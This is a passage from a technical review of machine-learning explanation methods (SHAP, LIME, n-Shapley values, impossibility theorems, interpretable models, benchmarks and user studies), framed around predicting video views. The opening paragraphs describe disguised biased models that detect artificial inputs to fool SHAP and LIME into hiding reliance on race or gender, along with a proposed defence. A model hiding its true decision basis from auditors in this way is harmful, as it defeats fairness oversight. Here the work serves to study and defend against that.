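*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results on data about reoffending, violent crime and credit. SHAP and LIME both correctly ranked race or gender as the most important feature when the model was openly biased. But when a disguised model made nearly the same decisions on real cases, both methods attributed them to unrelated features.

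Chauhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the COMPAS data and got nearly identical results. The deception works better the more accurately the model detects artificial inputs, which they measured with an F1 score. SHAP became gradually less reliable as the score rose above about 0.5, while LIME stayed reliable up to about 0.75 and then failed abruptly.

Chauhan and colleagues propose multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product stayed reliable until about 0.75 and then declined more gradually than LIME. This is weak evidence for the defence because, as they acknowledge, each disguised model targeted either LIME or SHAP, never the combination. The product is also hard to interpret, because SHAP values can be negative and two negative scores multiply to a positive one. They justify the product partly by saying, incorrectly, that SHAP values lie between 0 and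 1.

Avoiding unrealistic inputs seems a better defence. Conditional SHAP does this in principle, if it estimates the missing features well. PrecWD's total effect is also vulnerable when its calculation changes a feature without regard to the others. The effect of a unit change to a real video is harder to fake, if the changed video is also realistic. The deception is impossible with an additive model, because reacting to unusual combinations of features requires interactions.

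### Why the methods disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that the same study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Methods can give different results even when each is correct. Suppose a linear model adds 30 views per minute of length and 5 views per point of readability. A video is 2 minutes longer than average, and its script scores 20 points above average. Length ranks first by the effect of one more unit. SHAP multiplies each effect by the feature's difference from average, which gives $30 \times 2 = 60$ for length and $5 \times 20 = 100$ for readability, so readability ranks first. In a deep network, the choice of baseline and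 the treatment of correlated features add further differences.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense, because each follows from different assumptions, and they want researchers to report those assumptions. Their argument applies to this example, but when a creator asks how one more minute would change the prediction, there is a correct answer that some methods don't give.

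*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets modellers control the amount of disagreement during training. This may reduce confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness, since two methods can give the same result without measuring what the user wants to know.

SHAP and LIME can also agree on results that look like mistakes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that both methods, along with integrated gradients and partial dependence, can give importance to a feature that has no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose a video's views depend on how loudly the presenter speaks, and the recorded volume is the sum of the voice and unrelated background noise. The best prediction subtracts the noise from the recorded volume, so noise gets a negative weight even though videos with more background noise get just as many views.

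Such an explanation is faithful, because the model uses the noise measurement. It is misleading only when someone reads it as a statement about viewers. A linear model's coefficient and PrecWD's total effect would be negative too, so using a model with built-in explanations wouldn't avoid the problem.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that for flexible models, a SHAP value at one input can't reliably show whether raising a feature would raise the prediction. The result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some reference data. Linear here means that in a model without interactions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's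 own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME generally isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

A model that uses only a video's length is enough to show the mechanism. Let half of the reference videos last 12 minutes and half last 60. The model predicts 500 views for a 12-minute video, and a thirteenth minute would add 10. Completeness requires the attribution to equal 500 minus the average prediction:

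| Prediction for a 60-minute video | Average prediction | Attribution at 12 minutes | Effect of a thirteenth minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 400 | 100 | 10 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 10 |
| 700 | 600 | −100 | 10 |

A flexible model could also predict that adding a thirteenth minute loses 10 views, without any of the attributions changing. The attributions depend on what the model predicts for hour-long videos, which doesn't matter for the creator's decision.

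The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models can combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't because their slope is the same everywhere.

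Bilodeau and colleagues then consider a user who has to choose between two hypotheses, such as "the prediction rises" and "the prediction falls", knowing only the attribution. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct choice over all models for which the first hypothesis is true. Sensitivity is the same for the second. For any decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

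A coin flip also achieves a total of 1, so the attribution guarantees no improvement on guessing.

This result concerns the worst models in the class, and attribution might work better on a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the average case. They show that for a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$, the attribution at a chosen point has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

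They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all the tests, both at showing which direction raised the prediction and at identifying the features it was most sensitive to. On the five tabular data sets, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On the three image data sets, every method was close to chance, but those tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few users would ask about a single pixel.

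The theorem limits what users can infer from attributions that meet two requirements, as SHAP's do. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP values still correctly divide up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. The theorem also doesn't rule out direct tests of the model. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and repeated runs work for larger ones. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models that respond to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, as long as the predictions can't change too abruptly.

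The theorem doesn't apply to unit changes because they aren't complete. In the running example, the unit changes of 5 and 2 don't add up to the prediction of 4 or to its difference from the average.

### Where SHAP and additive models meet

The theorem concerns an attribution at a single input. In the one-feature example, subtracting the SHAP value at 12 minutes from the value at 13 minutes gives exactly 10, because the average prediction cancels.

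Bordt and von Luxburg prove a general version of this. For an additive model, the marginal version of SHAP returns each feature's own curve, shifted to average zero, even if the features are correlated. When they trained an additive model on a travel data set and applied standard SHAP software to the model, the estimated values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

Conditional SHAP doesn't have this property. In the additive model $f = 2a - b$, marginal SHAP gives a plain script an attribution of 1 in every video. With the earlier correlated data, conditional SHAP gives it 0.55 in a long video and 1.15 in a short one, because it also counts what can be inferred about the length from the script.

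When a model has interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg split its prediction into terms for single features, pairs and larger groups. As described earlier, SHAP shares each larger term equally among its features:

$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac12 \sum_j f_{ij} + \tfrac13 \sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

They propose *n*-Shapley values, which report the terms for groups of up to $n$ features separately. If the model has no larger interactions, these values recover it completely. In the running example with $n = 2$, a long video gets the following terms:

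| | Average | Script | Length | Pair | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain script | 1.7 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Technical script | 1.7 | −2.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1 |

Changing the script from technical to plain raises its own term by 3.5 and the pair term by 1.5, which gives the correct unit effect of 5. The script's ordinary SHAP value rises by only 4.25.

Even with this correspondence, the calculation can take a lot of computation. Bordt and von Luxburg evaluate every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Models with only pairwise interactions need just one ordering of the features and its reverse, as explained earlier. An ordinary laptop took 23 seconds to explain 100 insurance predictions from the pairwise network of Richman and colleagues. For 854 features, the same method would need 1,710 average predictions per explanation, whereas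 the number of subsets has 258 digits.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, train an additive model to produce SHAP values for a black box in a single pass. At each training step, they hide a random set of features and fit the additive model to the black box's expected prediction given the visible ones:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x;S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S} \phi_T(x_T)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

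$S$ is the set of visible features, drawn with Lundberg and Lee's weights, and $f(x;S)$ is the expected prediction. A term $\phi_T$ counts only if all of its features are visible, which prevents it from absorbing effects that belong to other terms. Adding up a feature's share of each term then approximates its conditional SHAP value, with an accuracy limited by the quality of the training. On synthetic data with ten features, the errors were smaller than those of FastSHAP, an earlier method in which a network computes every attribution from the complete input.

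Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP fully describes a model only if the model has no interactions. Bilodeau and colleagues' argument works even with one feature, and so no interactions. The two results are probably compatible, because Enouen and Liu appear to consider SHAP values at all inputs together, while Bilodeau and colleagues consider one input.

The proof leads to a practical check, which is to train an additive model on the same data. If it predicts as well as the black box, interactions probably matter little and users can generally trust SHAP. Enouen and Liu tried this on three tasks:

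| Task | Black box | Additive, no interactions | Additive, with some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species from land data (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species from photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

On the first two tasks, SHAP values would hide important interactions, but a user could replace the black box with an additive model that includes a few interactions and predicts slightly better. For the photographs, each term of the additive models covers one image patch or a block of nine, and neither model predicts nearly as well as the black box.

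The check isn't conclusive, because an additive model can do badly if it is poorly trained, and two equally accurate models can make mistakes on different cases. Enouen and Liu also mention fitting the additive model to the black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes, which compares the two functions more directly.

### Interactions and single numbers

Reporting interactions separately requires many more estimates than reporting one value per feature. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which speeds up the estimation. It runs the original model on a sample of feature subsets, fits decision trees to the results and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. It can then correct the interactions for the estimated difference between the trees and the original model. Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP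 had lower errors than the best earlier methods.

ProxySHAP relies on the kind of second model that Xie and Liu criticize. The correction can remove the resulting bias, but it is noisy. For interactions among $k$ of $n$ features, its variance can grow in proportion to $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of samples. With 854 features, the correction needs far more than 854 samples for pairs and far more than 729,316 for groups of three. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for problems with fewer than 30 features. Without the correction, the result describes the trees and only approximates the original model.

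In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) question whether one number per pair of features can describe an interaction. In their example, the output is 1 if an odd number of three yes-or-no features are present and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows only two of the features can't do better than guess one half, so no pair has an effect of its own. Some interaction scores are therefore zero for every pair, which hides the three-way interaction. Others spread it over the pairs as values of 1/4 or −1/4, which suggests pair effects that don't exist.

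Their alternative gives each feature three numbers, based on how much knowing the feature improves the prediction when different sets of other features are already known. Uniqueness is the smallest such improvement. Redundancy is the improvement from the feature alone minus the smallest improvement, and synergy is the largest improvement minus the improvement from the feature alone. In the example, each feature has a uniqueness and redundancy of zero and a synergy of 1/2. These numbers can show that features work together, but not whether raising a feature would raise or lower the prediction.

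The paper's abstract presents the problem as a fundamental flaw in pair scores, but its theorem covers only this example, and Aghilar and colleagues say it isn't a universal impossibility. A separate term for all three features, as in the decomposition by Bordt and von Luxburg, would also describe the example correctly. But even where only pairs interact, one number describes only one input. In the running example, the pair term for a long video is 1.2 with a plain script and −0.3 with a technical one.

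### Matching the method to the question

| A user's question | Suitable method | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| What would changing this feature do to this prediction? | Run the model with and without the change | The changed input should be realistic |
| What would a very small change do? | Gradient | Can be wrong for a whole unit |
| What would the change do on average in a group of cases? | Average the changes over that group | Opposite effects can cancel |
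| Why is this prediction above or below average? | Marginal SHAP | The values are not unit effects |
| Why does this prediction differ from one reference case? | Integrated gradients, or SHAP with that case as the reference | The answer depends on the reference |
| How does learning this feature's value change the expected prediction? | Conditional SHAP | Includes what the feature reveals about others |
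| Which few features roughly describe the model near this case? | LIME | Check how well the surrogate fits, and repeat with new samples |
| Do these two features interact in this case? | Four runs, changing neither, each one and both | Describes only this case and these changes |
| Does the model use this feature at all? | Vary the feature across its range in many cases | A SHAP value can be zero because interactions cancel |
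| Would changing this feature affect real viewers? | An experiment or a causal analysis | An explanation of the model is not enough |

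## Do the models predict well and explain correctly?

A total effect describes the model, so advice based on it can be no better than what the model has learned. Xie and Liu tested PrecWD's predictions on 6,528 videos from health organizations and on 4,445 videos that trusted sources had identified as misinformation. They split each collection into ten parts, trained on eight, validated on one and tested on one, then rotated the parts and averaged the results. The table gives the mean squared error for daily views, so lower is better.

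| Model | Health videos | Misinformation videos |
|---|---|---|
| PrecWD | 165.4 | 140.2 |
| PrecWD without the footage network | 181.1 | 151.3 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 183.3 | 163.1 |
| Best ordinary deep network | 191.9 | 155.7 |
| Wide & Deep | 200.5 | 180.9 |
| PiLiD with 20 intervals | 231.9 | 206.8 |
| Linear regression | 285.6 | 881.0 |

PrecWD's error is about 10% lower than that of the best conventional rival in both studies. In the health video study, that rival predicts a video's views by averaging those of the three most similar videos. When PrecWD doesn't use the footage, its lead over this rival falls from 17.8 to 2.2, so about seven-eighths of the lead comes from the footage rather than from how PrecWD handles the named features. The comparison with Wide & Deep is more favourable to PrecWD, which keeps more than half of its lead without the footage.

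Some of the printed numbers are doubtful. In their text on the misinformation videos, Xie and Liu give PrecWD's lead as 3.988 over the best deep network, 11.398 over nearest neighbours and 29.206 over Wide & Deep. All three figures imply that PrecWD's error is 151.7, but their table gives 140.2. At 151.7, the lead over the best competing model would be 2.6%, and the version without footage would be slightly better than the full model. In the health results, five-nearest-neighbours and one of the support vector machines have the same scores to three decimals on two measures, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

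The ranking also depends on the scale. Xie and Liu trained the same models to predict the logarithm of a video's total views, with its age as an extra feature. On the health videos, the error was 2.411 for PrecWD, 2.520 for linear regression and 2.560 for Wide & Deep. Linear regression's error was less than 5% higher than PrecWD's on this scale, compared with 73% higher on daily views. Squared errors in daily views depend heavily on a few very popular videos, so PrecWD's advantage there may come largely from those. If the logarithm is natural, an error of 2.411 also means a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of almost five.

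Neither study's main table includes an additive model or boosted trees. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, and are a standard choice for tabular data. Xie and Liu argue that additive models struggle with many features, but they don't test one on their videos. Without these two comparisons, we can't tell how much accuracy a creator would lose by using a simpler model whose effects are easy to read.

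### What the parts of PrecWD contribute

An ablation removes one part of a model, retrains the rest and measures how much worse the predictions become.

| Version of PrecWD | Health videos | Misinformation videos |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 165.4 | 140.2 |
| Without the piecewise-linear part | 213.4 | 175.1 |
| Without the deep network | 191.9 | 159.4 |
| One weight per feature instead of a curve | 189.7 | 153.5 |
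| Without the pair part | 187.4 | 156.0 |
| Without the footage network | 181.1 | 151.3 |
| Without attention | 175.1 | 153.5 |

The piecewise-linear part matters most. On the health videos, removing it raises the error by 29%, and replacing its curves with straight lines raises it by 15%. About half of its benefit therefore comes from including linear terms, and the rest from letting their slopes vary.

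This is the best evidence for PrecWD's design, which is justified only if it predicts better than an ordinary deep network with a separate footage network. The version without the piecewise part is close to such a network, and it does much worse. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Xie and Liu chose their small deep network for working best alongside the curves. A network used without the curves might need to be larger.

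The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Xie and Liu tried 25 sizes and types of deep network within PrecWD, and the errors ranged from 165.4 to 180.3, a spread about as large as the effect of removing the footage. The published result is the lowest of the 25, so it is slightly optimistic if they chose it using the same test scores. They say they tuned the baselines the same way.

### How accurate are the other designs?

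The tests of PiLiD, now mainly of historical interest, also left out boosted trees. On bicycle rentals, Guo and colleagues measured a squared error of 0.068 for PiLiD, 0.071 for an ordinary deep network and 0.101 for a GA2M. On three classification tasks, PiLiD's AUC was 0.009 to 0.013 higher than the deep network's. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

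PiLiD needed a lot of data to do well. On simulated data with 20,000 cases, it beat random forests and support vector machines, but with 5,000 cases, one of those methods beat it in four of the five settings. This may explain why PiLiD did worse than plain Wide & Deep in both of Xie and Liu's studies, which had 6,528 and 4,445 videos.

Thielmann and colleagues compared their NAMformer with XGBoost, a common version of boosted trees. On Californian house prices, XGBoost had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.173 for NAMformer and 0.306 for a neural additive model. On four classification tasks, the AUCs of NAMformer and XGBoost differed by at most 0.003. But NAMformer's predictions include the output of an uninterpretable transformer, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well readable curves alone can predict. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a better test because it is an additive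 model that builds its curves from small trees. Its AUCs on the same four tasks were within 0.002 of XGBoost's, even without pair terms.

The evidence for the pairwise interaction network comes from one data set and one split. Richman and colleagues trained it on 610,206 French car insurance policies and tested it on 67,801 others, using the Poisson deviance, a standard error measure for counts:

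| Model | Test loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Same claim rate for everyone | 25.445 |
| Generalized linear model | 24.102 |
| Generalized additive model | 23.956 |
| Transformer, average of several networks | 23.711 |
| Pairwise network, single | 23.740 |
| Pairwise network, average of ten | 23.667 |

The additive model achieves 84% of the improvement from the constant rate to the best result. Only the average of ten pairwise networks beats the averaged transformer. Each network is a sum of pair terms on a logarithmic scale, but if the average is taken over predicted claim rates, the combined model loses that form and becomes harder to interpret. The table contains no boosted trees.

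Kadra and colleagues tested mesomorphic networks on 35 classification data sets with between 690 and 539,383 cases, tuning each method for up to 100 trials or one day. The mesomorphic networks' performance didn't differ significantly from that of CatBoost (a version of boosted trees) or an ordinary network of similar design. Any average disadvantage is probably small, though a non-significant difference doesn't prove the methods are equal. On the 18 data sets with two classes, the mesomorphic networks performed significantly better than a neural additive model.

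Xu and colleagues compared NIMO with Lasso (a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero), neural additive models and mesomorphic networks on three real data sets. NIMO was the most accurate on superconductors and about as accurate as the others on diabetes progression and Boston house prices. They did not include boosted trees in the comparison.

### Current benchmarks

Tabular foundation models are now the strongest competitors on small and medium-sized tables, where they are more accurate than boosted trees. They are trained in advance on many tables and use in-context learning to predict for a new one. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* compares such models with trees and interpretable methods on four collections of classification tasks, including TabArena-Lite. Its own method, TICL³, runs the foundation model TabICLv2 on the training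 cases and fits a single linear formula to the predictions. For each new case, it then corrects the formula using the 400 most similar training cases. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the number of data sets in brackets.

| Model | CC-18 (69) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
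| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| XGBoost | 84.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Neural additive model | 82.7 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The EBM nearly matches CatBoost on two collections and trails it by 0.9 and 2.0 points on the other two. This supports Rudin's view that readable models need not lose much accuracy on structured data, at least compared with boosted trees. The EBM trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points.

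TICL³ closes most of that gap, but its formulas don't show everything its predictions depend on. A feature can also influence which training cases count as similar, and therefore which formula the method produces. This is clearest in a faster variant, which combines linear formulas fitted in advance and is almost as accurate as the main version, at 85.5% on CC-18. For 43.8% of the real cases tested, every coefficient for the predicted class is zero, so the explanation contains no features even though the predictions still vary from case to case.

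These results are limited evidence about predicting video views. The comparison used at most 1,600 training cases per data set and fixed settings for the trees, which may favour foundation models. Predicting views is also a regression problem, and the differences between models are larger in regression. On 119 regression data sets, the typical error, as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation, was 0.479 for TabICLv2, 0.515 for TICL³, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.601 for the EBM.

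### Tests with known effects

The most direct way to check an explanation is to use synthetic data. A researcher chooses a formula, generates outcomes from it, trains the model and compares the reported effects with the formula. This tests both whether the model learned the formula and whether the explanation describes the model, without separating the two. The result also depends on how closely the formula resembles the model being tested.

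In simulations, NIMO's accuracy depended on whether the data matched the model's form. Xu and colleagues generated outcomes from equations of the same form as NIMO and trained each method on 200 cases. With 50 features, NIMO's squared error was 0.38, compared with 6.31 for a mesomorphic network and 13.72 for an ordinary network. NIMO also recovered the true coefficients and set those of irrelevant features to zero, whereas Lasso gave some irrelevant features nonzero coefficients. This test shows that the training procedure works when NIMO's assumptions hold. When the outcomes instead followed $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$, NIMO predicted poorly until Xu and colleagues added squared features by hand.

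The PiLiD simulations mentioned earlier compared learned and true curves only in a plot. Thielmann and colleagues put a number on the comparison for NAMformer. They generated outcomes from the formula

$$y = \sum_j s_j(x_j) + \prod_j x_j + \text{noise}$$

and measured how closely each learned curve matched the corresponding $s_j$. The score, $R^2$, is 1 for a perfect match and negative for a curve that fits worse than a flat line.

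| Model | 3 features | 9 features |
|---|---|---|
| NAMformer, range over three ways of encoding features | 0.81–0.87 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Neural additive model | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| EBM | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Generalized additive model with splines | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression | 0.47 | 0.09 |

NAMformer's lead with nine features is large, but the scoring may be unfair to the additive models. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 x_2$ and both features average 0.5. The formula has no separate curve for $x_1$, yet one more unit of $x_1$ raises the outcome by 0.5 on average. The test would count an additive model's correct report of this average effect as an error. Purification resolves the same ambiguity by moving average effects out of the pair terms. The averages in the table also hide large differences between curves. The EBM's scores for nine features have a standard deviation of 0.74, so a few very bad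 curves may account for much of its low average.

Kadra and colleagues used three artificial data sets from a public benchmark for explanations. One of the benchmark's measures, faithfulness, is the correlation across features between a feature's attribution and the change in the prediction when that feature is removed.

| Data | Mesomorphic network | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.882 |
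| Non-linear | 0.621 | 0.970 | 0.796 |
| Piecewise | 0.841 | 0.990 | 0.929 |

The mesomorphic network does best on the linear data, where an ordinary regression would have been enough. Both post-hoc methods score higher on the other two data sets. On those two, however, the mesomorphic network does better on a different measure, how well the attributions predict the effect of disturbing the input. Over five measures and three data sets, Kadra and colleagues count seven wins each for their network and Kernel SHAP. The count gives all five measures equal weight, although one of them is agreement with Shapley values, which SHAP is designed to estimate. Kadra and colleagues also applied SHAP and LIME to a separate network, so the scores reflect differences between the models as well as between the explanations.

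Another of their experiments is more informative about unit effects. They trained a mesomorphic network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and it classified every point correctly. They then applied the linear formula it generated for one point to that point's neighbours. On average, the formula was right for 84% of the ten nearest points in each group and 77% of the nearest 200. A formula can thus be right for its own case but wrong for nearby cases, and someone asking about the effect of a change needs the right answer for those nearby cases.

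TICL³ was tested differently, on data in which only some features generate each outcome and those features differ from case to case. Each method received the number of relevant features and had to identify them. Its F1 score is 1 if it picks exactly the right features and 0 if it picks none of them.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICL³ | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
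| EBM | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| LIME applied to TabICLv2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Kernel SHAP applied to TabICLv2 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients applied to TabICLv2 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On all four tasks, the post-hoc explanations of the black box identified the relevant features better than the interpretable model did. The paper lists these results only for reference, because the post-hoc scores don't determine any prediction. That is a fair reason to separate them when the question is how a model computes its output, but a weak one when a biologist wants to know which genes matter, an application the paper mentions. In that case, an approximate explanation of a more accurate model can be more useful than an exact explanation of a less accurate one.

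Xie and Liu do not test PrecWD against known effects in the main text of their paper. They write that no standard quantitative method exists for evaluating interpretability and rely on user studies instead. But PiLiD, from which they took the piecewise curves, had already been tested against known effects in a simulation. A similar test for PrecWD could take the real feature values, generate views from them with a chosen formula, and compare the reported total effects with the true ones. It would also reveal errors caused by the network that generates artificial videos.

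### Tests that remove features

With real data, nobody knows the true effects, so researchers test an explanation by removing the features it ranks highest. They can do this in two ways, which measure different things.

One way to check how much a model relies on a feature is to keep the trained model and replace the feature's value, for instance with its average. If the prediction barely changes, the model wasn't relying much on that feature in this case. But the altered input may be unlike any real case. Another way is to remove the feature from the data and train a new model. This avoids unrealistic inputs but measures how much the remaining features can compensate, which isn't a property of the original model. If a data set contains a video's length in minutes and again in seconds, a model may rely entirely on the minutes, yet a new model trained without them would predict just as well.

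Xie and Liu's ablations of feature groups are of the second kind. Removing the webpage features raises the error on health videos from 165.4 to 189.5, while removing the description features raises it to 174.6 and removing the transcript features raises it to 170.5. Yet the five largest total effects all belong to description or transcript features. Both results can hold, because descriptions and transcripts probably share much of their information, so either can partly replace the other, and a feature with a large effect per unit may vary too little to improve predictions much. Still, the ablation gives creators a reason not to treat the ranking of total effects as a ranking of what drives views.

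Kadra and colleagues also removed features one at a time from census data on income. The loss of accuracy matched the mesomorphic network's ranking of the features more closely than it matched the rankings from four other methods. The test covered only one data set and each method's top five features, so the result is suggestive at most.

The tests of TICL³ are of the first kind. They replace features with their averages, starting with the one that most supports the predicted class, and measure how steadily the probability of that class falls as more features are replaced. A steady fall scores 1 and an unrelated pattern scores 0. All the methods explained the same TICL³ predictor. Its own coefficients scored 0.470, higher than LIME (0.449) and Kernel SHAP (0.384) but lower than REAL-X, a separately trained feature selector (0.534).

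These scores need to be read together with accuracy, because a simple model is easy to describe whether or not its predictions are right. Without its local corrections, TICL³ is an ordinary linear model with one formula for all cases. On ten data sets, this version was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the full method, but it scored higher on the removal test (0.610 against 0.530).

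### Right about the model, wrong about the data

Murdoch and colleagues' distinction between descriptive and predictive accuracy also applies to a reported effect:

$$\text{reported} - \text{true} = (\text{reported} - \text{model's}) + (\text{model's} - \text{true})$$

The first difference is a failure of explanation, and the second is a failure of learning. PrecWD's total effect for a single video, with the other features held fixed, avoids the first failure but not the second. The same is true of an additive model's curves.

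NIMO's failure on squared features is an extreme case. Suppose the three features are independent and spread symmetrically around zero. NIMO can represent only a straight line in each feature when the others are at their averages, and no combination of its terms helps to predict $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$. It therefore does best by predicting the average outcome every time, with all coefficients equal to zero. Those coefficients describe NIMO perfectly, but a reader who took them as findings about the data would conclude that none of the three features matters, even though together they determine the outcome apart from noise.

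High accuracy doesn't rule out a failure of explanation or a failure of learning. The simple PiNet described earlier was accurate, but its coefficients were a failure of explanation. Failures of learning are harder to notice, because a model can learn the wrong effects and still be accurate on all the available data.

### Rival models with the same accuracy

Correlated features are the main reason. Suppose the true outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise with a variance of 1. Both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. A rival model uses the slopes $1+\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Its predictions differ from the correct ones by $\delta(x_1 - x_2)$, so its expected squared error is

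$$1 + 2\delta^2(1-\rho)$$

With $\delta = 1.2$, the slopes are 2.2 and −0.2, which gives $x_2$ an effect with the wrong sign. The cost depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | Error of the correct model | Error of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.88 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.03 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the wrong sign lowers accuracy by 3%. Removing PrecWD's transcript features lowers its accuracy by about as much, and its accuracy varies much more than that among its 25 tuned versions.

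Training on a different sample can produce such a rival by chance. In a linear regression with $n$ cases, the standard deviation of each estimated slope is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(1-\rho^2)}}$$

With 200 cases, the number in NIMO's simulations, this is 0.07 for uncorrelated features and 0.50 at a correlation of 0.99. With 6,528 cases, it falls to 0.09 at the same correlation. Strong correlations are likely among PrecWD's features because many of them come from the same text or footage. Neural networks add another source of variation, since different random starting weights can lead to different functions with similar errors.

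The same problem appears in real data. Xu and colleagues took five models with comparable accuracy on the diabetes data and ranked the features in each by their slopes at the average input. Body mass index and one blood measurement took the first two places in all five models. Another blood measurement, labelled s1, ranked third for Lasso and last of ten for NIMO. They attribute the differences between those two models to groups of strongly correlated features, because each model may pick a different feature from the same group. On the Boston housing data, access to highways ranked first for NIMO and last of 13 for the neural additive model, though there the models may also have learned different interactions.

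To check for this, researchers can retrain the model several times, with new samples and new starting weights, and report how much each effect varies. Few papers on these designs do this. Guo and colleagues averaged PiLiD's curves over 20 runs, which can hide disagreement, since a curve that rises in half of the runs and falls in the other half would look flat. The stability score for TICL³ measures how much an explanation changes between similar cases, not between trained models. The same comparison also shows that stability isn't enough. REAL-X had the most stable explanations, but a simple classifier using the features it selected reproduced the model's decisions only 50% of the time, compared with 89% for TICL³.

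Xie and Liu report that all but one of PrecWD's effects are statistically significant. They don't specify in the main text whether the test compares retrained models or only different videos within one model. If it compares only videos, an effect could be highly significant and still change sign after retraining. Their cross-validation already produced ten trained models, so computing each effect in all ten would have required little extra work.

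Models can give the same combined effect for several features even when they give different separate effects. In the example with two correlated features, raising both by one unit changes the prediction by 2 in the correct model and by $2.2 - 0.2 = 2$ in the other. Accurate models tend to give similar results for changes that resemble differences between real cases. A creator who has drafted a new script could therefore compute all its features, enter them together and compare the prediction with the old script's. The difference combines the effects of readability, vocabulary and length, and is probably more reliable than the estimate for any one of them.

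## Do the explanations help people?

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help the person reading it. Xie and Liu tested whether PrecWD's explanations help by asking students how much they trusted a model and how useful they found it. Other researchers have measured what people do with an explanation, such as predicting a model's output or catching its mistakes.

### PrecWD's user studies

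Xie and Liu recruited 174 students from two national universities in Asia and randomly assigned each to one of five models. The students all first took the same short lesson, which used a made-up model with unnamed variables. They learned that a weight of 0.3 means the predicted viewership rises by 0.3 units when the variable rises by one.

The students then watched a World Health Organization video about tobacco and saw the seven features with the largest weights in their assigned model. They had to answer four questions about these weights correctly before they could continue, with hints after wrong answers. Finally, they rated the model on two established questionnaires, one on trust in automated systems and one on usefulness. Excluding students who failed an attention check left 140, with these mean ratings:

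| Model shown | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PrecWD | 2.183 | 2.101 |
| Wide & Deep | 1.820 | 1.810 |
| SHAP, applied to PrecWD's predictor | 1.429 | 1.304 |
| Model based on a variational autoencoder | 1.202 | 1.160 |
| PiLiD (piecewise Wide & Deep) | 0.676 | 0.548 |

The main text doesn't give the scale's range, but a mean of 0.548 rules out the common range of 1 to 7. If the scale ran from −3 to 3, PrecWD's ratings were high and PiLiD's were just above neutral. PrecWD's lead over Wide & Deep is significant at the 5% level, and its leads over the other three are significant at the 0.1% level. With about 28 students per group, these significance levels imply a lead of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations over Wide & Deep and at least 0.9 over the others.

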